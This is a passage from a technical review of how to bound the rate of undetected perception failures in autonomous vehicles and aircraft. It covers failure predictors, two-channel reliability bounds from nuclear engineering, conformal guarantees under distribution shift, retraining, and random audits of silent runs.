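| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that artificial changes are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing networks, although they note the weak results for fog and brightness. A safety argument needs more than this, because the correlation could be 1 even if every network lost twice as much accuracy in real snow as in artificial snow. The study also measured perception accuracy, not a predictor's miss rate.

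Closed-loop tests show a similar difference between kinds of failure. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a small physical self-driving car with a simulated version. Individual steering predictions were similar in both, but the cars did not always drive the same way. Deliberate attacks on the camera images were much more effective in simulation, and the failures they caused there did not correlate with those in the real world.

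### Comparing simulated and real miss rates

The most direct answer to Popov and Strigini's objection would be to compare simulated and real miss rates for each kind of fault, using the same perception network, predictor and threshold. Pooled rates can match even when the rates for each kind of fault differ. For example, if the predictor missed 1% of glare faults and 30% of blur faults in simulation, but 30% and 1% in reality, equal numbers of each fault would give a pooled miss rate of 15.5% in both.

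*RoboMonitor* (2026) ran its predictor as part of the closed loop and detected 11 of 12 failures in simulation and 15 of 18 on a real robot. But the simulated robot was sorting a toolbox and the real one was packing reels, so the difference in detection rates could come from the task, the simulator or chance.

*CheckVLA* combines artificial disturbances with natural failures that the researchers kept out of the predictor's training. Two people who could not see the predictor's scores marked when each failure first became visible and when recovery was last possible. These marks let a test count late alarms as misses. The researchers also removed one family of disturbances at a time from training and tested the predictor on it. This gives some indication of how the predictor handles unfamiliar faults, but it does not bound the miss rate on kinds of fault that nobody thought to create.

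Making a useful comparison for every kind of fault can take a lot of data. If the predictor misses 6 of 20 natural blur faults, the observed rate matches the simulated 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 54%. Showing that the real miss rate is no higher than 35% would take about 270 natural blur faults. If a tenth of all faults involve blur and 1% of runs contain a fault, collecting them would take around 270,000 runs, nine times as many as directly testing whether the joint probability is below 1 in 10,000.

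Staging faults can make this practical. A team could produce 270 real blur faults on a closed taxiway, recreate each run in the simulator and compare the predictor's response run by run. For their runway detector, Moss and colleagues similarly suggest flying a representative selection of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly. In both cases, real tests can confirm the simulator only at the severities and in the conditions the team can safely create. The team would still need natural faults to measure how common each kind is and how many are not on the list.

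## Making a claim when the dependence is unknown

A team may know how often perception fails but have too few faults to measure how often the predictor misses them. It can still state one bound with certainty. Every run with an undetected failure is a run with a fault, so

P(fault and silent) ≤ P(fault).

In the invented taxi test, this gives 1%, ten times the true joint probability of 0.1%. The team would have to use the same 1% if the aircraft had no predictor, so including the predictor does not strengthen the claim.

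Knowing how often alarms sound does not help show that the predictor catches faults. With faults in 1% of runs and timely alarms in 5.85%, the alarms could cover every fault or none of them. The alarm rate can only show that the predictor must miss some faults. If it raised an alarm in just 0.5% of runs, for example, it would miss at least half of the faults.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* likewise finds the assumption-free bound safe but too weak to be useful. It also explains how multiplying probabilities can mislead when failures tend to coincide. If every component must work, the product is too cautious, because coinciding failures affect fewer runs. If harm requires all the components to fail, as it does for perception with a predictor, the product is too optimistic. The paper also shows that a certificate built on a fitted statistical model of the dependence can miss the true value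 entirely, and that collecting more data does not fix this.

To claim a rate of undetected failures below the fault rate, a team needs a further argument about how the two components fail together. An assessor can state how confident they are that the dependence is mild, or engineers can build a monitor simple enough to be free of errors or design the system to keep the two components separate.

### Putting a number on the doubt

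Nuclear engineers met this problem in protection systems with two software channels. Either channel can shut down the plant, so the system fails only if both fail on the same demand. In one licensing case, the engineers claimed failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for the channels and multiplied them to get 1 in a million. They argued that both claims were cautious enough to offset any modest dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (pfd is the probability of failure on demand), object that this argument relies on pessimism about each channel to offset optimism about joint failures, without measuring either.

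One proposal is to ask the assessor for a single number, their confidence that the failures are "not worse than independent". This means that the true probability of a joint failure is at most pA × pB, where pA and pB are the channels' failure probabilities and A is the better channel. The claim covers a range because exact independence is a single point on a continuous scale, and nobody could reasonably be 90% sure of it.

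Let d be the assessor's doubt, the probability that the dependence is worse than this. With probability 1 − d, the joint probability is at most pA × pB. With probability d it may be higher, but it can never exceed pA. Taking the worst value in each case gives

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB × (1 − d) + pA × d.

If pA is 1 in 10,000, pB is 1 in 1,000 and the doubt is 10%, the first term is 0.09 in a million and the second is 10 in a million, so nearly all of the bound comes from the doubt. To claim 1 in a million from this formula alone, the assessor would need a doubt below about 0.9%.

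Tests of the whole system can reduce the bound. If the system handles N demands without failing, a high joint probability becomes less believable, and Bayes' theorem calculates by how much. The assessor has given only one number, though, and many detailed beliefs are compatible with it. Littlewood and Povyakalo prove that the most pessimistic of these can put all the doubt on a single joint probability z. With q = pA × pB, the bound after N clean demands is

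[q(1 − q)^N (1 − d) + z(1 − z)^N d] / [(1 − q)^N (1 − d) + (1 − z)^N d],

where z takes whichever value up to pA makes the result largest. A very high z would almost certainly have caused a failure during the tests, and a very low z does little harm, so with enough tests the worst value lies in between.

With the same two channels, a claim of 1 in a million requires 43,667 failure-free demands at 10% doubt and 1,055 at 1% doubt. A test that counted only system failures, without considering the channels separately, would need about 3 million failure-free demands for 95% confidence.

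The two kinds of claim differ because Littlewood and Povyakalo bound only the average of the assessor's belief, which is the probability that the next demand causes a failure. After the 43,667 demands, the average under the most pessimistic belief meets the target, but that belief still gives a 3.8% chance that the true joint probability is about 24 in a million, which would make every copy of the system about 24 times worse than the target. They caution that their result is conservative only for the average.

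This approach is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which assessors can seldom justify. The conservative version starts from a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and uses the most pessimistic distribution that fits it. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Bishop and colleagues have applied this to the staged release of self-driving cars. Early deployments keep the risk small, and safe operation then tightens the prediction.

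### Where the doubt comes from

Littlewood and Povyakalo see choosing the doubt d as a major difficulty of their method. They found engineers and regulators willing to claim 90% confidence in independence, usually because of how the channels were designed and built. Data to support such figures are scarce. In the report version of *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (2012), they could cite only Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programs. For 139 of 162 pairs of programs, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis "not worse than independent", which suggests a doubt of 14.2% for a random pair.

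That figure is probably too low even for the student programs, because a test often fails to reject a hypothesis only for lack of enough failures to judge by. Littlewood and Povyakalo add that the task was not comparable to a real safety-critical application. They would like operators to record each time one channel fails and the other prevents harm, but they know of no system where this is routine.

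They think the formula may be most useful for challenging other people's claims. A regulator can calculate the largest doubt compatible with a claim, then ask whether the evidence justifies a doubt that small. More testing of the whole system raises this limit far more than better channels do. For a claim of 1 in a million with the two channels above, the limit is 2.4% after 10,000 clean demands, 11.3% after 50,000 and 21.1% after 100,000. Making the product of the channel claims ten times smaller raises the last figure only to 22.9%.

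### What independence means for a predictor

These formulas do not apply directly to a failure predictor. Each channel of a protection system can fail on any demand, so pB can be defined without reference to the other channel. A predictor can miss a fault only when perception has failed, so its probability of a miss is conditional on that failure.

If a team uses the overall probability of silence in place of pB, "not worse than independent" means only that the predictor is silent on faulty runs no more often than on runs in general. Almost any useful predictor meets that condition. But in the taxi test the predictor was silent on 94% of runs, so the product is 1% × 94% = 0.94%, which is barely below the 1% fault rate.

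*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers an AI model that writes software (the builder) and another that checks it. It offers a more useful comparison, between the checker's miss rate on flaws that someone else inserted and its miss rate on the builder's own flaws. It recommends comparing the rates for each class of flaw, because a checker may fail independently of the builder on one class and together with it on another.

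For perception, let p be the fault rate and m₀ the miss rate on staged or injected faults. The doubt d is now the probability that the predictor misses operational faults more often than m₀. The reasoning of Littlewood and Povyakalo then gives

P(fault and silent) ≤ p × [m₀(1 − d) + d].

With p = 1%, m₀ = 0.5% and d = 10%, the bound is 0.10%, ten times a target of 1 in 10,000. The doubt acts like an additional miss rate, so even if the predictor caught every staged fault, the bound could not fall below p × d.

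Only the operational faults that the predictor catches reduce this doubt, because a run without a fault provides no evidence about misses. To meet the target, the average miss rate must be at most 1%. The same Bayesian calculation, applied to the miss rate, shows that the predictor must catch 8 operational faults in a row if the doubt is 10%, but only one if the doubt is 1%.

By comparison, showing a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence without any prior belief takes 299 caught faults in a row. The assessor's opinion accounts for most of the difference. Under the most pessimistic belief, there is still a 4% chance that the miss rate is around 12% after the 8 caught faults. A regulator should therefore be wary of a 1% doubt about a learned predictor, because that opinion replaces nearly 300 observed faults.

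The formula also requires the team to know p. If the team has only an estimate from tests, it must use an upper bound on p and allow for the chance that the bound is wrong.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the question of dependence for one kind of design. They started from the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. Its primary channel had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary channel was hard-wired and much simpler, and engineers might argue that it had no design faults.

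Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it operated. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and let pB now be the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

The inequality holds because the system cannot fail if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, the argument assumes the worst case, in which B fails whenever A does.

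The multiplication is valid because, if we already know pA, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. A's failure depends on which demand arrives, whereas B's perfection was determined when it was built and is the same for every demand. With two ordinary channels, demands that are difficult for both make the product of their failure probabilities wrong. Here, the worst-case assumption already covers such demands, because it allows an imperfect B to fail on every demand on which A fails.

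For a failure predictor, this is the earlier formula with m₀ = 0, so the bound becomes p × d, where d is the doubt that the predictor is perfect. The advantage is that engineers can support a claim of perfection with mathematical proofs and complete code reviews, which cover all inputs at once.

### Uncertainty about both probabilities

Nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor should also be less confident in B, because its developers may have made the same mistake.

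For example, an assessor might think the requirements are equally likely to be sound or flawed. If they are sound, pA is 0.02% and pB is 0.2%. If they are flawed, pA is 0.18% and pB is 1.8%. The averages are 0.1% and 1%, and their product is 1 in 100,000. But averaging the products for the two cases gives 1.64 in 100,000, because both probabilities are high when the requirements are flawed.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both channels and assuming that such a fault always causes failure. Once C covers all the reasons for linked beliefs,

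P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average values for pA and pB without a common fault. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, a figure borrowed from the limits that British nuclear assessors place on such claims. With PA at 1 in 1,000 and PB at 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both values to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000. At that point, only better evidence about common faults would help.

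Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, take another approach, which Littlewood and Rushby summarize as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too, can be 85% confident that the joint probability is below 1 in 100 million. This holds whatever the dependence between the two beliefs. The remaining 15% chance that the joint probability is higher could account for most of the average risk.

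### From two channels to a monitor

Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to monitored architectures, in which one channel does all the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm if it violates a safety requirement. This fits a failure predictor better than the two-channel model, because the monitor's misses are defined only where the working channel fails. Their bound is

rate of missed failures ≤ M + F × PB,

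where F is the failure rate of the working channel, PB is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of missed failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. If taxi runs replace hours of operation, a fault rate of 1% and a PB of 1 in 1,000 give 1 in 100,000, plus M. The analysis adds a similar term for false alarms, weighted by how much harm they cause.

An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows why M matters. Two engines stopped over Europe because their feed tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. One of the two computers that controlled the fuel pumps could no longer send its commands, but the system still rated it the healthier of the two. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit unless both fuel computers had failed. The monitor therefore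 depended on the same faulty health rating as the system it monitored.

### Why a learned predictor does not qualify

The taxi aircraft's predictor missed 10 faults, so it is certainly imperfect. PB is therefore 1, and the formula reduces to the fault rate. One miss would have been enough to set PB to 1, since Littlewood and Rushby say that any failure found in final testing invalidates the claim of perfection.

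Having no recorded misses would do little to support a claim of perfection. The designers of a predictor with a conformally calibrated threshold choose its miss rate, such as 5%, and a chosen rate of misses is incompatible with that claim. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that any machine-learning model for a real-world task could count as even possibly perfect, because failures are too easy to find.

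In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is small enough to be practically equivalent to perfection. A predictor that misses even 1% of faults is far from that standard.

The worst-case assumption can also mislead a team that applies it to test results. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, points out that under this assumption either B is perfect or B fails whenever A does. A single test in which A fails and B works rules out the second possibility, so the team would calculate that the system is perfect. In the taxi test, the first of the 90 caught faults would have led to the conclusion that the predictor was perfect. The assumption gives a safe bound before testing, but it can give absurdly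 optimistic results when used to learn from individual failures. Popov recommends scrutinizing such assumptions and modeling the outcome of each channel, which also lets the assessor learn how the channels' failures are related.

### What a simple check can claim

A short, verified program has a better chance of qualifying. Suppose the taxiing aircraft also carries a satellite positioning receiver accurate to within 0.5 meters, and the check raises an alarm whenever the camera's cross-track estimate differs from the receiver's by more than 1.5 meters. Any camera error above 2 meters makes the difference larger than 1.5 meters, so the check catches every violation of the 2-meter contract. It will raise some false alarms for errors between 1 and 2 meters. The program needs only a few lines, and engineers can prove that it makes this comparison correctly and quickly enough for the fallback.

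But the proof doesn't cover the accuracy of the receiver. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish whether a monitor evaluates a property correctly from whether that property correctly indicates danger. The second can vary from one occasion to the next, so they treat it as a matter of reliability rather than perfection.

Their example is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data system. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover.

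The receiver's errors therefore need a term of their own:

P(fault and silent) ≤ P(receiver off by more than 0.5 m) + P(fault) × P(check is imperfect).

Suppose the receiver is off by more than 0.5 meters in at most 1 in 20,000 runs, and the assessor gives the check a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The bound is then 5 + 1 = 6 in 100,000, which meets the target of 1 in 10,000. The bound does not require the camera and the receiver to fail independently, because the first term counts every receiver error, including those on runs where the camera is accurate. Counting them all is possible because a receiver error, unlike a predictor's miss, is defined on every run.

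The drawback is that the receiver must be almost as dependable as the whole system is supposed to be. A team with such a receiver might prefer to use it for steering. In many applications, a check is practical only if its task is simpler than full perception, such as detecting whether a solid object is ahead.

### What Synergistic Simplex requires

*Synergistic Simplex* builds on a check of this simpler kind. A verified safety layer detects obstacles with LiDAR, without machine learning. It is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Obstacles farther away must be taller to be covered, which determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned perception misses such an obstacle, the safety layer brakes.

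The new design also lets the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection to avoid braking hard for an obstacle in the next lane. The theorem requires lane detection to be independent of obstacle detection in a structural sense, not a statistical one. In the paper's graph of dependencies between software functions, two functions are independent if no path of arrows leads from either one to the other.

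Under this definition, two functions can share a camera, or even part of a neural network, and still count as independent. In the paper's main experiment, a single end-to-end network produces both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data. Bad light could therefore degrade both outputs without violating the independence condition.

The theorem guarantees safety when obstacle detection fails and lane detection is correct. It offers no such guarantee when both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the driving plan unsafe, f₂ the same for an obstacle error, and f₃ the probability that a lane error corrupts the safety layer. If both functions fail, the probability of an unsafe plan is f₁ in the original design and

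f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

in the new one. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, it rises from 20% to 56%. The paper acknowledges the increase but places such cases outside the guarantees of both designs. A safety argument still needs to bound how often both functions fail, which requires paired data or one of the arguments above.

The paper also forbids the safety layer from using anything that obstacle detection depends on, because a single fault could then cause both to fail. Under this rule, a predictor that reads the perception network's internal features would not count as structurally separate, even though those features can help it recognize errors.

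In the main experiment, the car met an obstacle that the learned system had missed. Each design was tested ten times with the obstacle in the car's own lane and ten times with it in a neighboring lane. When the obstacle was in its own lane, the car hit it every time with the learned system alone but always stopped with either design that had a safety layer. When the obstacle was in a neighboring lane, the car finished only 10% of the routes with the original safety layer and 70% with the one that used lane detection.

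This is good evidence that the new design avoids unnecessary braking, but it provides little evidence about dependence. The researchers inserted only obstacle errors, always in clear daylight, and assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles.

### What separation cannot remove

Using different sensors, physical principles or training data removes some shared causes of failure. This can justify a smaller doubt d or shared term M in the formulas above, but it doesn't supply a value for either.

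Separating components does not remove every common cause of failure. Dense fog scatters both visible light and laser pulses, so it can blind a camera and a LiDAR check together. Two networks trained on different images may both fail on a scene missing from both training sets, and Gottschalk and colleagues found strongly correlated errors even between such networks. A shared clock or a misunderstood requirement can also cause components that share no sensor to fail together.

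If engineers can bound the miss rate in each condition, they can allow for these causes without assuming anything about where the faults occur. *Conservative bound for probability of failure* (2013) does this for a protection system with one hardware channel and one computer channel. It divides the demands into classes and distributes the failure probability among them in whatever way makes the system fail most often. The same idea works for a predictor. Suppose faults occur in 1% of taxi runs, but nobody knows in which weather:

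| Weather | Share of runs | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fog | 0.5% | 50% |
| Rain | 9.5% | 10% |
| Clear | 90% | 1% |

In the worst case, every foggy run has a fault, which contributes 0.5% × 50% = 0.25% to the joint probability. The remaining faults, in 0.5% of runs, all occur in rain and contribute 0.05%. The joint probability is therefore at most 0.30%, less than a third of the assumption-free bound.

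For this design, prohibiting taxiing in fog would lower the bound to about 0.1%, because the worst case would then have all the faults occur in rain. Halving the miss rate in clear weather would not change the bound, with or without that rule.

Enforcing the rule requires a way to recognize fog that still works in fog, such as a visibility measurement from the airport. A predictor that flags unfamiliar images could also help, but Dario and colleagues' predictor made needless rejections, which were especially harmful in fog.

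## Keeping the bound valid after retraining or in new conditions

A bound on undetected failures applies to one perception network, one predictor and threshold, one controller and one mix of conditions. When any of these changes, the team has to work out which measurements still hold and can be reused. Showing that a joint probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a miss, and few teams could repeat that for every new version of a network.

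### What each change invalidates

| Change | Measure again | Still usable | Provided that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Fault, miss and alarm rates | Control proof, mix of conditions | Contract and controller are the same |
| New predictor or threshold | Miss and alarm rates | Fault rate | Testers recorded faults without acting on alarms |
| New controller | Control proof, all rates per run | Error rates for each true state | Errors depend only on that state |
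| Familiar conditions in a new mix | Frequency of each condition | Joint probability in each condition | Nothing has changed within a condition |
| New kind of weather or place | Fault, miss and alarm rates there | Results for the old conditions | The system is the same |
| New sensor | Fault, miss and alarm rates | Control and fallback proofs | The fallback does not use the sensor |

A retrained network makes different errors, so a lower fault rate is not evidence that the monitor's old miss rate still holds. In Terrosi and colleagues' driving simulator, training the network further made the car's safety monitor less effective.

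A simple, separate check greatly reduces the testing needed after retraining. In the earlier example, a satellite receiver checked the camera's position estimate, and the bound was 5 in 100,000 for receiver errors plus the fault rate times 1 in 1,000. Retraining the network affects only the fault rate. The bound stays within 1 in 10,000 as long as faults occur in at most 5% of runs, and 59 runs without a fault are enough to show that at 95% confidence.

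If the team only makes the predictor more sensitive, the old bound on misses remains valid. Every earlier alarm still sounds, at the same moment or sooner, so misses cannot become more common. The team has to measure handovers again because there will be more of them. If the team makes the predictor less sensitive, it has to measure the miss rate again.

Changing the controller can invalidate a miss rate even when perception and the predictor stay the same. Feldman and colleagues' simulated drone collided in 52% of flights, and their predictor raised an alarm in a learned danger region. When they made the flight planner avoid that region, the drone still collided in 32% of 50 flights, mostly near the corners of obstacles. Because the planner avoided the danger region, the new errors all fell outside it, and a predictor calibrated to miss at most 10% of failures would have missed them all.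 In their preferred design, the original controller flies until an alarm sounds, so behavior before the alarm is unchanged and the calibration still applies.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of the same effect when robots update their safety margins, because the new control policies may change the distribution of the calibration scores.

A bound can also become invalid even if no one changes the system. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and operator behavior among the reasons a calibrated guarantee may not strictly hold in use.

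### When only the mix of conditions changes

If the team has measured the joint probability separately in each condition, it can calculate the overall figure for a new mix:

P(fault and silent) = Σ (share of runs in condition s) × (joint probability in condition s).

In the earlier weather example, the joint probability was 0.005% in clear weather and 4.55% in rain. With rain in 10% of runs, the overall figure was 0.46%. If the aircraft moves to an airport where it rains in 30% of runs, the figure becomes

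0.7 × 0.005% + 0.3 × 4.55% = 1.37%.

This calculation requires only weather records, not new faults. To get an overall upper bound, the team has to use an upper bound for each condition and allow for the chance that any of them is wrong.

The calculation fails if the joint probability within a condition changes. In the same example, 80% of the rainy runs were in drizzle, where the joint probability was about 0.14%, and 20% were in downpours, where it was 22.2%. Suppose the new airport also has rain in 10% of runs, but half of those runs are in downpours. The joint probability in rain rises from 4.55% to 11.2%, and the overall figure rises from 0.46% to 1.12%. Weather records that only distinguish rain from clear weather would show no change. A scratched lens or a retrained network can also raise the joint probability in every condition at once.

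### CUBICS: keeping a separate account for each situation

CUBICS, the method of Herd and colleagues, organizes evidence in this way. Engineers choose context dimensions, such as rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. Each combination is a situation, so these three dimensions give eight. For a situation with r successes and s failures, CUBICS calculates three shares that add up to 1:

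belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The expected probability of success is the belief plus the uncertainty times a prior guess, which is normally 0.5. For fog at dawn or dusk, where the detector found 5 of 22 people, the belief is 5/24 = 0.208 and the uncertainty is 2/24 = 0.083, so the expected probability is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 25%. CUBICS then weights the situations by how often they occur to get an overall estimate.

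Across all situations, this gave the same 65.3% for people as pooling the data, but with 21 times the uncertainty. Pooling hides how little is known about rare situations and about how often each situation occurs. In a simulation with known failure rates in eight situations, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles and remained less certain for the rarer situations.

A safety argument needs a bound, not just an expected probability. For 5 successes in 22 independent trials, the 95% lower bound on the success probability is 9.4%, well below the expected 25%. The prior guess also matters when data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimate for the foggy situation rose from 21.7% to 28.3%, but the estimate for clear days hardly changed.

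The prior makes gaps in the evidence visible. With a prior guess of 0.5, an untested situation counts as failing half the time. If that situation makes up 0.1% of runs, it adds 5 in 10,000 to the overall failure probability, which is five times a budget of 1 in 10,000.

When the situation is uncertain during operation, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the system assigns 80% to rain and 20% to clear weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the one for clear weather. This can blur the difference between the two failure estimates. Suppose the system always assigns 80% to the correct weather in the taxi example. The estimate for rain falls from 4.55% to 1.4% because the many clear runs each add a fifth of a success to the rain count. The overall figure is still right for the original mix if the team weights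 each kind of weather by the average probability the system assigns to it, here 26% for rain and 74% for clear weather. If it then rains in 30% of runs, the average probability assigned to rain rises to 38%, and combining the blurred estimates gives 0.61% instead of the true 1.37%.

Herd and colleagues tested a related problem by assigning results from clear days to harder situations. This made the estimates for those situations too optimistic, especially where data were scarce, although their uncertainty remained higher than for clear days.

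The CUBICS paper acknowledges that its method assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and never discounts old evidence. Suppose one situation has 10,000 successful runs on record when a retrained network begins to fail in 1% of them. After 1,000 more runs and 10 failures, the estimated failure rate is 11 in 11,002, or about 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Engineers should therefore restart the counts after each change that affects perception or the predictor.

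The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten yes-or-no dimensions give 1,024 situations, most of which would have little data. Herd and colleagues evaluated a detector without a failure predictor. To track undetected failures, a team would count a run as a failure only when perception fails and the predictor raises no alert.

### What guarantees under shift require

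Some methods keep a calibrated miss rate valid when the faults themselves change, at the price of a larger bound. For a predictor calibrated on N failures with a limit of ε, Feldman and colleagues state a result equivalent to

miss rate ≤ ε + N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²),

where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of failures. (The paper prints the underlying inequality for coverage the wrong way round.)

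If the kinds of failure stay the same and only their shares change, d is at most half the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose glare caused 90% of the failures at calibration and blur 10%, and the shares are now 70% and 30%. Then d is at most 0.2. With 25 calibration failures and ε = 5%, the bound on the miss rate rises to 39.6%.

A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Once the team has set the threshold, the faults the predictor would miss form a fixed set. Changing the distribution of faults can change the probability of that set by at most d, so the miss rate is at most ε + d, or 25% in the example. This has the same form as the shift term in Fallback-Safe MPC.

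The actual loss may be much smaller. Feldman and colleagues changed where the simulated drone started, and therefore which pillars it tended to hit. When the 25 calibration failures included both kinds of collision, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix they tested, but when one kind was absent, the miss rate rose steeply as that kind became more common. A team therefore gains more from recording some failures of every kind than from matching their proportions exactly.

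All these bounds depend on a limit on d, which concerns faults rather than images in general. A new airport may look different without producing new kinds of fault, or look much the same and produce several. Tests that compare ordinary images from before and after a move therefore cannot show whether new kinds of fault have appeared. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study using COVID-19 data, found that two standard tests detected a shift on every prediction task, whether the guarantee had held up or failed badly.

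Other methods need different information about the shift:

- *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) requires a known limit on the divergence between the old and new distributions of whole trajectories. For a given amount of calibration data, the method works only if the shift is small enough.
- Methods for covariate shift need to know how much more or less probable each kind of input has become. They also assume that the relation between input and outcome has not changed. A new lens could break that assumption.
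- Methods for label shift allow the frequencies of the outcomes to change, but assume that the inputs belonging to each outcome look the same as before.
- Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its threshold as it learns which earlier predictions were wrong. In the COVID-19 study, it restored average coverage under severe shift, but its predictions became much less informative.

Adaptive methods have a particular difficulty with undetected failures, because nobody tells the system during operation that it has missed one.

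### Why the log looks normal

Suppose the taxi network still has faults in 100 of 10,000 runs after retraining, but the predictor now catches only 40 of them instead of 90. Undetected failures rise from 10 to 60, while alarms in the operating log fall from 585 to 535, which an operator could easily mistake for an improvement.

Incident records are incomplete for the same reason. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a service that runs AI agents, notes that its collection contains only failures that were eventually detected. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) shows that an offline audit of AI agents cannot recover missing facts about what happened in deployment, so someone has to collect fresh evidence.

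Checking only the runs with alarms cannot find silent faults. This leads to what medical researchers call verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if doctors give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive, they will overestimate the share of ill patients that the first test detects.

Counting accidents is a poor substitute for counting missed faults because most missed faults may do no damage. If one in 50 leads to an accident, 10,000 runs with 10 missed faults have an 82% chance of no accident. With 60 missed faults, the chance is still 30%. Observing no accidents in 10,000 runs bounds the accident rate at 3 in 10,000, but at one accident per 50 missed faults, that bound still allows missed faults in 1.5% of runs.

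### Auditing a random sample of silent runs

The remedy is to choose silent runs at random and check each one against better information than the system had at the time. For the taxiing aircraft, this could be a track from a surveyed positioning system, corrected after the run. If auditors check 3,000 independent silent runs and find no fault, the 95% upper bound on the share of silent runs with a fault is

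1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.0998%, or about 0.1%.

This is the probability of a fault given silence. Multiplying it by the share of silent runs, 94%, gives a bound of about 0.094% on the joint probability. This bound does not assume that perception and the predictor fail independently. A run with an alarm can also contain a missed fault if the alarm came too late, so auditors have to check those runs and add any misses they find. There are only a few hundred, so they can check them all.

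The original taxi system would probably show at least one fault in this audit. It had 10 missed runs among 9,415 silent ones, so a sample of 3,000 would contain about three. Showing a joint probability below 1 in 10,000 would take about 28,200 silent runs without a fault, nearly as many as a direct test. But the aircraft makes these runs anyway, so the team pays only for the reference data and the checking.

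In the taxi test, auditing only a tenth of the silent runs, as described earlier, would find one missed fault on average. If it finds one, the 95% upper bound on all missed faults is about 46. With 90 caught faults, the miss rate could be as high as 34% instead of 10%.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* examines the same problem in medicine. Corrections applied afterwards work badly when the data contain few missed cases. The paper recommends planning from the start to check a random sample of patients with negative results. In one of its examples, only 97 of 6,745 such patients had received the definitive test.

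The sample must also stay random after selection. Heavy rain might disable the reference system on the same runs where the camera fails. If auditors drop the runs without usable reference data, they may drop most of the faults. The cautious alternative is to count each of these runs as a missed fault, but with 30 such runs among 3,000, this raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 1.4%. The monitor in *Post-Audit Mirage* likewise assumes that missing results are unrelated to the outcome, and it cannot detect an undeclared violation of that assumption.

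Audited runs from the same day, like frames from the same drive, are not independent tests. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector, used in software that extracts data from technical documents, that raised no false alarms in 207 cases. If the cases were independent, the upper bound on the false alarm rate would be 1.4%. Allowing for related cases raised the bound to between 4% and 11%. If 3,000 audited taxi runs came from 60 days and each day counted as one independent test, the upper bound on the share of days with a fault in the audited runs would be 4.9%. Auditors should therefore spread the sample over as many days, aircraft and airports as possible.

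### What European aviation guidance asks for

Issue 2 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) covers both monitoring and changes. This preliminary, non-binding guidance applies to systems that assist people or work with them.

It asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the intended operating domain, outputs stay within performance limits, and the system's confidence is high enough. None of these checks compares an output with the truth, so an ordinary-looking image that produces a plausible but wrong position with high confidence would pass all three.

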